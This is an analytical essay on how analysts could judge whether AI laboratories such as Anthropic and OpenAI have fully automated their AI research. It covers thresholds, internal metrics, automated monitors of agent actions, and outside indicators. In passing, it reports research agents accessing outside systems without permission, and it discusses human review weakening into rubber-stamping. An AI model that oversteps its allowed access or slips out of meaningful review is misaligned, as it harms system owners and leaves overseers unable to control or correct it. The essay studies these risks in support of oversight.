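OpenAI had met its intern goal by its own measurements, but the goal allowed a lot of human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* is right to treat the 3.1 workdays as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace, since an agent can run for eight hours and produce very little.

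According to OpenAI's figures, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that its agents produced. This is weak support for the company's statement that people still set the direction, because a decision to cancel a project can fit into one sentence.

In Anthropic's case, much depends on what "supervises" means. A researcher might read every result and often send the AI back to try again, or might only glance at a summary. Both would count as AL4 if the AI did most of the task, but in the second case the AI would be much closer to running the research. How Anthropic arrived at its percentages also matters, and the next section covers that.

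A foreign analyst who accepted all these statements as true could have written an accurate report that was either alarming or reassuring, depending on the definition used. Both companies had automated AI R&D to some degree by CSET's definition, and OpenAI had met the intern standard it had announced a year earlier. But neither company had fully automated anything by the definitions in "Superintelligence Strategy" and from Fist and colleagues. Anthropic had not reached its twofold threshold, and OpenAI had not published enough to show whether it had reached the same threshold.

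### How close Anthropic has come to twofold acceleration

The answer on speed soon became less clear. Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

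That same week, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement).

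Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's estimate doesn't settle the matter. Its range includes values well below 2, and it uses a different baseline. METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If AI was already helping during METR's baseline period, the acceleration measured from Anthropic's baseline could be larger than METR's figure. It could be smaller if Anthropic had an especially fast stretch earlier.

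Readers may also disagree about how much of the acceleration AI must cause to meet the second condition. Suppose that progress has exactly doubled and that AI accounts for 60% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.6 times the old rate, and extra compute and other inputs would have supplied the rest. Anthropic would meet the condition if AI only has to be the main cause of the acceleration, but not if AI has to double the pace by itself.

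The August and November statements are not directly comparable either. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR compared how fast capabilities were improving with how fast they had improved in the past. So the change from "not twice" to "about twice" may reflect the different measure as well as faster research at the company.

METR had better access than a foreign intelligence agency could expect, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it still ended up with a wide range. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check how METR weighed it. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

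He also said that, according to METR's findings, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, Anthropic was at or near a twofold acceleration in autumn 2026 but still some way from full automation. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this combination.

### The problem of small steps

A government could choose one of these thresholds and still not know when a rival had crossed it. MIRI calls this problem "salami slicing", strategists' term for an aggressor taking what it wants in steps too small to justify a response. It cites Ukraine and Taiwan as familiar cases. MIRI argues that AI is already progressing towards self-improvement in this way, because each new model makes researchers a little faster and no single model turns assisted research into automated research.

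The record at Anthropic supports MIRI's view. The share of AI R&D work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, an average of about four percentage points a month. A rival that had decided to object at 25% would have struggled to explain what had changed since 22%. Estimates of the company's acceleration also rose gradually. Thezvi reports at least 1.5 times from one model's documentation in September, about 1.7 times from another's, and about 1.9 times once METR included recent internal models.

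People can also hand over decisions gradually. At first a researcher might choose from a list of experiments that the AI proposes. Later she approves the whole list each morning, then looks only at the items the AI has marked as unusual, and finally reads a weekly summary. Each change saves her time, and she might not be able to say when she stopped directing the research. MIRI adds that developers can extend a model's abilities after training, with better tools and further adjustment, so these steps can happen without a new model.

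Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. They treat exact red lines as one way to shape a rival's view of the risks, alongside deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. They cite the American threat to answer a destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and also the law, where vague words such as "reasonable" constrain behaviour effectively. They add that tax law, one of the few areas of law that avoids such words, is particularly fragile. States could begin with a vague line and use detailed talks to explain how they would respond to particular developments.

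This is a good answer to part of MIRI's objection, because a state that doesn't know exactly where the line is has to leave a margin instead of stopping just short of it. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat the extreme case as clear, writing that a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation without people would obviously warrant disruption.

But ambiguity influences the state under threat, and the state making the threat still has to decide whether to act. In the cyber example, American leaders have left it unclear how much damage would bring a nuclear reply, but they would easily notice a power outage. With automated research, the threatening state would also be unsure whether the rival had automated its research at all, and keeping the rival guessing would not resolve that uncertainty.

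The comparison with law has a similar weakness. When a court decides whether a driver took reasonable care, the accident has already happened, both sides have presented evidence, and the loser can usually appeal. A government considering sabotage would have to judge on its own, from partial evidence, before the harm it feared had occurred. Its rival would dispute both the facts and the government's right to judge them.

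A vague line also makes compliance harder, because a state has to know roughly which research is safe. Fist and colleagues want thresholds to rest on careful analysis. They think concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about AI's future to compromise, because someone who thinks a tenfold acceleration is impossible loses nothing by accepting restrictions that apply only after one.

A government should give its analysts a precise definition of automated research, even if it keeps its public position vague because it thinks that this deters. It should write the definition before the evidence arrives, because officials who already want to act, or already want not to, will otherwise be tempted to choose whichever threshold suits them. With a written definition, two analysts with the same evidence would at least be answering the same question, though the change they are looking for may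 still be gradual. MIRI's remedy of drawing the line at an earlier stage raises questions of timing that are discussed later.

### A working definition

For the purposes of intelligence warning, a laboratory has fully automated its AI research if, in its main effort to build its next model and for at least a month:

- AI systems choose which ideas to pursue, design and run the experiments, judge the results and decide what goes into the model; and
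- people neither make those decisions nor review them closely enough to change the course of the work.

People may still set the overall goal and the budget, and they may keep the power to shut everything down. A manager who could stop the research but does not help choose its direction is not directing it. Because the definition refers to the "main effort", a side project in which a few agents work without human direction does not count, and a company cannot escape the definition by leaving people in charge of something unimportant.

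The month is somewhat arbitrary. A laboratory might let its AI systems run everything for a weekend as an experiment, and a rival should not treat that as a change in how the laboratory works. But if research were moving very fast, a month could be too long to wait, so an analyst should report a shorter period of full automation as a warning even though it did not meet the definition.

The hardest thing to judge is whether researchers closely review the AI's work. If they reject a third of its proposals, they are plainly still in charge. If they approve everything, they may have stopped paying attention, or they may be reading carefully and finding that the AI is right. An analyst would need to know how long they spend on each decision and whether they understand enough to disagree. This is hard to learn through foreign intelligence, but if every signature counted as human direction, a laboratory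 could avoid meeting the definition of automated research by having researchers sign proposals without reading them.

The definition leaves out speed because full automation and acceleration could each occur without the other. The analyst should report speed separately, using something like Anthropic's two conditions and stating the baseline period. A government that mainly fears being outpaced will care most about speed, and might have reason to worry about a laboratory where people still make every decision. A government that mainly fears the rival will lose control of its AI should care more about who is making the decisions, even when progress is slow.

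By this definition, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had fully automated its research in September 2026, provided that their own accounts were accurate.

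## How AI companies measure automation from the inside

METR described its access to Anthropic's internal data as unprecedented. Its researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but could still give only a wide range for how much Anthropic had accelerated. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic has all its own records but did not sound much surer. Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

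A foreign intelligence service needs to understand the companies' own measures because it may find the same figures in a leaked document or a chief executive's speech, and all of them can mislead. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, some of which concern safety more than automation. They recommend using several together because no single metric tracks automation reliably.

### What AI can do on research tasks

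Companies often publish scores on tests that resemble AI research. RE-Bench, from METR, compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering problems, and OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate published papers from scratch. Chan and colleagues treat such scores as an early sign of automation, because a laboratory cannot hand its research to a system that is unable to do it. But these tests have clear goals and scoring methods, which real research often lacks. A test also stops measuring progress once systems score near the maximum. Anthropic reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

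Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's review of tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. METR judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. In the same report, from May 2026, METR estimated that the best public models could do tasks of about 12 hours half the time, but reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about an hour and a half. Both figures have risen at a similar rate, so the gap between them is not closing. An agent that fails half its long tasks needs a person or another AI system to catch the failures.

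Anthropic tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the original code can be improved, and that real training would not speed up by the same amount. Comparisons between models are more reliable because they all start from the same code, and they are good evidence that AI has improved quickly at pursuing a fixed goal. But the model doesn't choose the goal in this test, so it could score 52 even in a laboratory where people made every decision.

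Anthropic has also tested the less mechanical parts of research. In April 2026 it published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each solution by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves.

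The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Still, the project shows that AI could already run much of the research cycle when the problem was well chosen and the results were easy to score.

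To measure research judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

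These results suggest that people still had better judgement overall. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when researchers are going wrong and about 20% when they are doing well, it would win more than half of all decisions only if researchers were going wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The calculation is rough, because neither set of moments is a random sample and another Claude did the judging. Still, this test comes closest of all Anthropic's tests to measuring whether AI could direct research, and the score was rising.

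### Code and the work that Claude "leads"

Companies most readily quote AI's share of their new code. Google put this share at 50% on Alphabet's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. Later in 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all reporting 75% or more.

The companies may not all count the same thing. Anthropic can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative, partly because ordinary software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines.

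The share was a useful sign in early 2025, when it was in the low single digits at Anthropic, but it now has little room left to rise. It would reach 100% both in a laboratory where researchers still decided everything but had stopped typing and in one that no longer needed researchers.

The amount of code is even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to them for four years, so the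 company did not save four years of research time.

More code also means more to check, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. This could mean that the code was cleaner. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, were not significantly faster. Experienced researchers might do better, but the experiments show that heavy use of AI does not guarantee a gain in output.

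Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. The company examined Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 1% of the work in March. By August, the share was 26%.

A rise that large is unlikely to be a measurement error, though the exact level is uncertain. AI agents log everything they do in detail, while two researchers who settle a question over lunch may leave no record, so ratings based on records could overstate AI's share of the work. Claude might also rate work done by Claude too high or too low. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, but switching to a newer model for the ratings could distort both. Anthropic could check the ratings by having people rate a sample of the same records without seeing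 the model's answers.

The looseness of "supervises" is a bigger problem for an intelligence analyst. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition of "leads" does not require the supervisor to understand the work, so even at 100%, the index would not show whether researchers were still in charge.

Anthropic also reported that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. A second system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and sent about 50 of those to people. This shows that people relied on automated systems to choose which activity they reviewed. The 50 transcripts don't measure how much research people were reading, because both systems look for dangerous behaviour,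 not weak research.

### How fast staff think they are working

Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, staff using the best internal model reported producing around 12 times as much, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

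METR considered the later answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on Slack, staff had given them little thought, and speeding up one person's work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company. Chan and colleagues add that people may overestimate a new tool because it is new and underestimate a familiar one because they have come to expect more of it. Surveys may also miss tasks that AI has taken over completely, because people no longer think of those tasks as part of their job.

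Even an accurate answer would not show how much faster the company was improving its models. Anthropic had estimated that to double its overall progress through staff productivity, it would need an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. Redwood interprets the estimate to mean that researchers' work would have to be about 40 times as fast, and guesses that about 5 times would be enough. If staff really were 4 times as productive, the company would still be far from doubling its progress by Anthropic's estimate, but close to it by Redwood's.

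The autumn evidence favours Redwood. Staff reported a 12-fold gain, while METR found that progress had roughly doubled and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If staff exaggerated, the doubling came with an even smaller gain. The comparison is imperfect because AI may have helped in ways that staff did not count, but 40-fold now looks much too high an estimate of the gain that accompanies a doubling of progress.

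METR relied more on benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae, it also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate depended on unreleased Anthropic models, including three that finished training between July and October. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

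All this happened while AI was mainly an assistant, though researchers described "signs of life" in its independent work, according to Globaia. METR had to ask the staff whether people or AI were directing the research, because no measure of progress, however good, would have shown this.

### Time, headcount, chips and money

A company can also measure how its researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI software to classify the activity on each researcher's screen. They would count it as strong evidence of automation if people spent less time writing code, designing experiments and analysing results, and more time instructing AI systems and checking their output. The software would miss any thinking done away from the computer, and it could not distinguish careful checking from scrolling. The most revealing result would be a fall in time spent checking while the laboratory's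 output kept growing, because this would mean either that the AI had become much more reliable or that people had stopped checking its work.

Headcount is easier to obtain but less informative. It may fall because a laboratory needs fewer researchers, or because of a funding problem or a change of strategy. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable shortly before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive and the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. A company could therefore keep hiring until it no longer needed researchers. A widening performance gap between its best and weakest researchers might be an earlier sign, since some people will use powerful tools much better than others, but individual research performance is hard to measure.

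How a company uses its compute is a more promising measure. Chan and colleagues would sort that use into training, evaluation, experiments, inference for the company's own staff and agents, and inference for customers. If AI is doing more of the research, internal inference should grow relative to customer inference, whereas both might grow together if the company is just expanding. This ratio can also mislead, because a more efficient model could do the same research with fewer chips, and a popular new product could raise customer inference enough to hide an increase in internal inference.

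Anthropic has published figures that put an upper limit on the share of its AI R&D compute used for research carried out by AI. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of all the compute used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the compute used for R&D that AI carried out. If the second amount of compute is part of the first, AI-driven R&D cannot have used more than about half the total, because its safety work would otherwise have used more compute than all the safety work in the company. The true share might have been far lower, and the limit depends on how Anthropic classified the work. Still, an analyst can sometimes learn more by combining two published percentages than from either alone.

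Compute's share of R&D spending is simple to calculate. It should rise as machines replace labour, but it also rises when a company trains bigger models. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so compute's share is 75%. If it doubles its compute spending to train a larger model, the share rises to about 86%, even though people do the same work as before. An increase is therefore weak evidence of automation unless the company also reports what the extra compute was for.

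### Who makes the decisions

Two of the metrics deal with authority more directly. One is a survey about important decisions, such as starting a large training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. Chan and colleagues propose asking the people involved whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. A company could add these questions to the form staff already complete when they approve a training run. The answers would be subjective, and researchers who want credit for their decisions might play down the AI's part.

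Another internal measure of automation is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. If agents could start large training runs by themselves, that would be strong evidence of extensive automation. A strict list is weaker evidence that people are in control, because managers may grant exceptions freely and staff may approve requests without reading them.

Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite a scale of AI adoption that Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, published in July 2026. On its third step, people step in only for exceptions, and on the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents. Cherny placed Anthropic on the third step, "pushing toward 4".

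These are individual remarks, but Cherny's scale suggests that companies could also usefully measure how much of the agents' work began with a human decision. A company would have to trace each run back to its origin, since one researcher's request might start a thousand agents. It would then have to determine whether the person chose the experiment or only asked for a better model.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a recent piece of work and question the staff behind it, who would have to answer without using AI. If staff could not explain 10% of contributions, auditing 22 chosen at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one they could not explain (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90).

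No laboratory has yet tried these audits, and the grading rules are still immature. Passing one would not prove that people were in charge, since a researcher can understand an experiment that an AI chose and ran. Failing one would be stronger evidence that they were not, because it is hard to argue that people are directing a project when nobody responsible for it can explain it.

### Telling full automation from heavy assistance

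Many of the available measures would look much the same just before and just after a laboratory met the working definition of full automation.

| Measure | Heavy assistance | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of new code | Could be 100% | Could be 100% |
| Research headcount | May be rising | May not have fallen yet |
| Compute's share of spending | High | High |
| Researchers' time | Mostly directing and checking AI | Little spent on either |
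| Choice of experiments and of what goes into the next model | People often change what the AI proposes | The AI's choices nearly always stand |
| Results when people join the AI | Better than AI alone | About the same as AI alone |

The last row describes the fairest test of whether researchers still matter. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. If mixed teams do better than AI alone, people are still contributing something. The experiment takes up skilled researchers' time, and its result will vary with the tasks and with how the teams are allowed to work together. It also shows only whether the company could do without people. The best evidence of whether it already does is a record of how often people change the AI's decisions and whether their changes improve the results.

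The companies have published related figures, but they are difficult to compare. Anthropic says Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It counted a session as a success only if Claude clearly succeeded without corrections. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI grouped tasks by length and looked only at successes, whereas Anthropic grouped them by difficulty and had a Claude model judge the outcome. Both figures could be right, and they do not show that Anthropic's agents were more independent.

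A single intervention might be a small correction or a complete change of direction. The intervention rate could also fall because the AI has improved or because people have stopped paying attention. Tracking defects in AI-produced work, as Chan and colleagues propose, would help distinguish these two causes. If people intervene less and defects stay rare, the AI has probably improved, but if defects that people should have caught are turning up later, supervision has probably weakened.

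Averages are least helpful near the threshold. Chan and colleagues describe a laboratory that has automated almost everything but one activity, such as setting the direction of research. By Amdahl's law, if people still do 2% of the original work at their old speed, research cannot go more than 50 times faster, however fast the AI is. Automating that 2% would remove the limit, although a chip shortage might impose another. An index based on the amount of work would rise only from 98% to 100%. Companies should keep a separate record of who makes the few decisions that the rest of the research depends on.

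AI companies have reasons to misreport their figures on automation. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and a company about to sell shares might exaggerate it. Outside auditors could check the figures, and Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for several of them. They rate the figures on important decisions and compute use as highly sensitive, because competitors could learn from them how a company works and what resources it has. AI's share of new code is already public, but it is much weaker evidence of whether people or AI systems are in charge.

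## What an outsider could observe

Foreign analysts usually have to work from electricity use, job advertisements, new products, papers and gossip, because they can't ask a laboratory's researchers how often they overrule the AI, as an insider could. Any of these sources can supply an indicator, meaning an observable fact that is more likely if the laboratory has fully automated its research than if it hasn't. The difference in likelihood is often small. A hiring freeze, for example, fits a bad financial quarter as well as it fits full automation.

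Outsiders also learn things late. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. The metrics are meant for companies to collect about themselves, and an outsider who has to estimate them will usually have them later still.

### Chips and electricity

If a company moved compute from serving customers to running models for itself, that would suggest automation, but outsiders can't see how a company divides its compute. They would have to estimate its total capacity, subtract what customers probably use, and try to work out what the rest is used for. Chan and colleagues think third parties could make rough estimates from spending, though these would not show in detail what the compute was used for.

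Customers might be the first to notice, through tighter usage limits or higher prices while the company is opening new data centres. But a large upcoming training run or a sudden rise in the product's popularity would have the same effect. Financial accounts appear quarterly at best, and a private company may publish none. The company can also easily hide a shift of computing power to automated research, since it decides how to label its internal work.

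The amount of power involved may also be small. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 automated researchers at once, the number in the "Superintelligence Strategy" illustration. Assume that each agent occupies between one and eight chips full-time, and that each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kW. The agents would then draw:

- at the low end, 10,000 × 1 × 1.5 kW = 15 MW; and
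- at the high end, 10,000 × 8 × 1.5 kW = 120 MW.

xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, has a capacity of about 946 MW. The entire artificial workforce would use about 2% to 13% of that.

The low figure could still be too high, because many agents can share a chip and an agent needs hardly any computing power while it waits for an experiment to finish. But the agents' experiments would need chips of their own. If those chips drew ten times as much power as the ones running the agents, the total would be 165 to 1,320 MW, and the top of that range is more than the whole site can supply. Heavy use of chips for experiments is poor evidence of automation, though, because human researchers run large experiments too.

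An analyst estimating by subtraction would easily miss a change of this size. If a company had 1,000 MW and its customers used 400 MW, misjudging customer use by 20% would put the estimate off by 80 MW, which is more than the agents would draw under most of the assumptions above.

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, from which an analyst can estimate capacity but not tell what is running on the chips. Electricity readings would reveal a little more. Fist and colleagues explain that training tends to draw more power, with large peaks when thousands of chips work in step, while inference can be lower and steadier. An operator might be able to disguise one as the other, though this would take extra resources. Even with a perfect reading, an analyst could not distinguish an agent planning an experiment from a chatbot helping a customer with a tax form, because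 both are inference.

AI Frontiers gives an example of how judging a rival's progress by its chip purchases could end badly. The United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and decides that China is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Large chip purchases show that a country could automate research on a large scale, but they are weak evidence that it has done so.

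### Hiring

A laboratory that no longer needs more researchers might stop recruiting them while spending more on chips. Analysts can track this fairly easily, since Chan and colleagues note that professional networking sites such as LinkedIn reveal headcounts and hiring trends. The count should include only researchers, because a company with a successful product will hire salespeople and lawyers whether or not it has automated its research.

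The kind of researcher a company wants may be more informative than the total number of researchers. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company which laid off junior research engineers and hired research scientists might expect to automate the engineers' work soon. That would be evidence of extensive AI assistance. Full automation would make the scientists unnecessary too, and a company would probably want to keep them longest.

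Companies stop hiring for many ordinary reasons. One is a shortage of cash, which was becoming more common in 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow by the end of the year. A company short of cash might well freeze hiring to pay for chips, which would look to an analyst like a sign of automated research.

A real hiring freeze would probably take six months or more to stand out from normal variation. A laboratory that feared sabotage could also keep advertising jobs it did not intend to fill, or keep paying researchers who had little to do. This would be one of the cheaper deceptions, because salaries cost little compared with a large data centre.

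### Jumps in efficiency and capability

If AI systems find improvements faster than people did, the laboratory should need less and less compute to reach a given level of performance. Outsiders can look for this in falling prices and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. However, it is hard to tell whether a gain came from a better algorithm, cleaner data or a larger training run.

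An old algorithm can look like a new discovery when a company trains at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when both used 10¹⁵ computing operations, and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that only increased the scale of its training could therefore seem to have found an algorithm four times as efficient.

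The best-known surprise of this kind is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. AI Frontiers quotes a press report that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. It argues that governments should watch for new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data as closely as they watch chips. This is sensible, but a new algorithm is much harder to spot before somebody releases a model that uses it.

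R1 would also have caused a false alarm. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into a single number. R1 scored 139.7, 6.6 points above the model DeepSeek had released 25 days earlier. At the frontier's recent pace, a gain of that size takes almost half a year. DeepSeek achieved it by training R1 to reason at length before answering, not by automating its research. OpenAI's first reasoning models had made this way of training models to reason public the previous September.

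Progress also sped up across the whole industry. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An analyst who treated a doubled pace as proof of automated research would have concluded in 2025 that research had been automated. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and cautions that it may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

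The index could detect a real acceleration only after some months. If the pace doubled, the frontier would gain an extra 14 points a year. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for a recent leading model, Claude Fable 5, extends about three points either way, so nearly three months would pass before the extra progress exceeded that margin. If the pace rose by half, this would take five or six months. Both estimates are optimistic because they ignore uncertainty about the old trend and the delay between training a model and releasing it.

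The index's points come from a statistical model of benchmark results, and a rise from 150 to 160 need not represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 130 to 140. The index could therefore rise in a straight line while something more important accelerates.

A laboratory can hide a jump in capability by releasing a weaker model than its best. Faking a jump is harder because outsiders will test whatever the laboratory releases, though it can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks.

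### Models kept inside

If a company keeps its best model for research, the gap between the models it uses and the models it sells may widen. Outsiders might suspect this if the company's releases slowed while its compute grew, or if a new product was far better than the last.

Companies also hold models back because the models need more safety testing, or because they lack the chips to serve millions of users. Governments can delay releases too. Fist and colleagues mention American restrictions on the deployment of Claude Mythos and a 30-day early access programme that lets defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers have the same capabilities. An analyst in Beijing who noticed a month's delay in an American release should probably suspect the programme first.

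Public rules give outsiders little help in detecting automated research. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models used internally, but Fist and colleagues point out that neither state requires disclosures specific to automated research. An outsider may learn about an internal model only when the company releases or mentions it. A company could keep quiet about an excellent model, or boast to investors about one that outsiders can't test.

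### Papers, staff and stray agents

A laboratory might stop publishing to protect discoveries made by its AI systems, or because those systems no longer needed papers to communicate. This would have been a better indicator ten years ago. Fist and colleagues write that OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how performance improves with more compute and data. By 2024, according to Chan and colleagues, many leading companies had stopped disclosing even how much compute they used for initial training. People still did nearly all the research at that point, and commercial rivalry is enough to explain the change.

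Outsiders also take a long time to recognise that a laboratory has stopped publishing. Papers often appear months after the work, so an analyst might need a year to distinguish a change of policy from a gap between projects. A laboratory with something to hide could meanwhile keep publishing its less important results.

Employees' accounts can reach outsiders much faster. Toner and colleagues value researchers' impressions of which work still needs people, but accept that these are sometimes misleading. Formal surveys are not much more reliable. METR found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little information about the overall level of risk.

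A foreign analyst should prefer specific statements to general ones. A statement such as "Nobody on my team has chosen an experiment since March" bears directly on who is running the research, and a second source could confirm or deny it, whereas "We are moving ten times faster" expresses a feeling. Legal protection may encourage more specific statements in the United States, where California already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a catastrophic danger.

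Leaks can overstate or understate a rival's progress. Employees may exaggerate it because they own shares or are frightened. AI Frontiers predicts that states will spread false information that understates their progress, because rivals have less reason to sabotage a state that seems to be behind.

Research agents might also leave traces on other people's computers. They download software, use online services and sometimes access systems without permission, as agents from several American companies did in 2026. The owner of an affected system may notice within hours or weeks, without any help from the laboratory. This is the only indicator here that can come from someone with no obligation to the laboratory. Such independent reports could matter because, according to Fist and colleagues, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose one such incident.

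An intrusion shows that a laboratory has capable agents and does not fully control them. It is much weaker evidence that the laboratory has automated its research. The agents might belong to a customer or be taking a security test that people designed. A third party could also imitate another laboratory's agents to cause trouble. A careful laboratory could prevent intrusions by cutting its agents off from the internet, though this would make them less useful.

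The delays below are rough judgements, counted from the change inside the laboratory to the time when a careful outsider might notice it.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | Likely delay | Hiding or faking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute moves from customers to internal inference | Large training run; more efficient service to customers | Three months or more | Easy to hide behind growth in total capacity |
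| Research hiring stops while compute spending rises | Cash shortage; change of strategy | Six months or more | Easy to hide with job advertisements and idle staff |
| Sudden gain in efficiency or capability | New human idea; bigger training run; copying a rival | Three to six months after the pace changes, plus any delay in release | Easy to hide; harder to fake under outside testing |
| Wider gap between internal and released models | Safety testing; government restrictions; too few chips | Until the company releases or mentions the model | Easy to hide, and easy to claim |
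| Publication falls silent | Commercial secrecy | About a year | Easy to hide by publishing minor work |
| Staff statements and leaks | Enthusiasm, fear or money | Days, or never | Hard to suppress completely; easy to fake |
| Agents' traces on outside systems | Security tests; customers' agents | Hours to weeks | Possible to prevent by isolating the agents; possible to imitate |

The fastest indicators depend on accidents or on someone deciding to talk. Analysts can monitor the others routinely, but those are slow, and a lab trying to hide full automation could disguise most of them at little expense.

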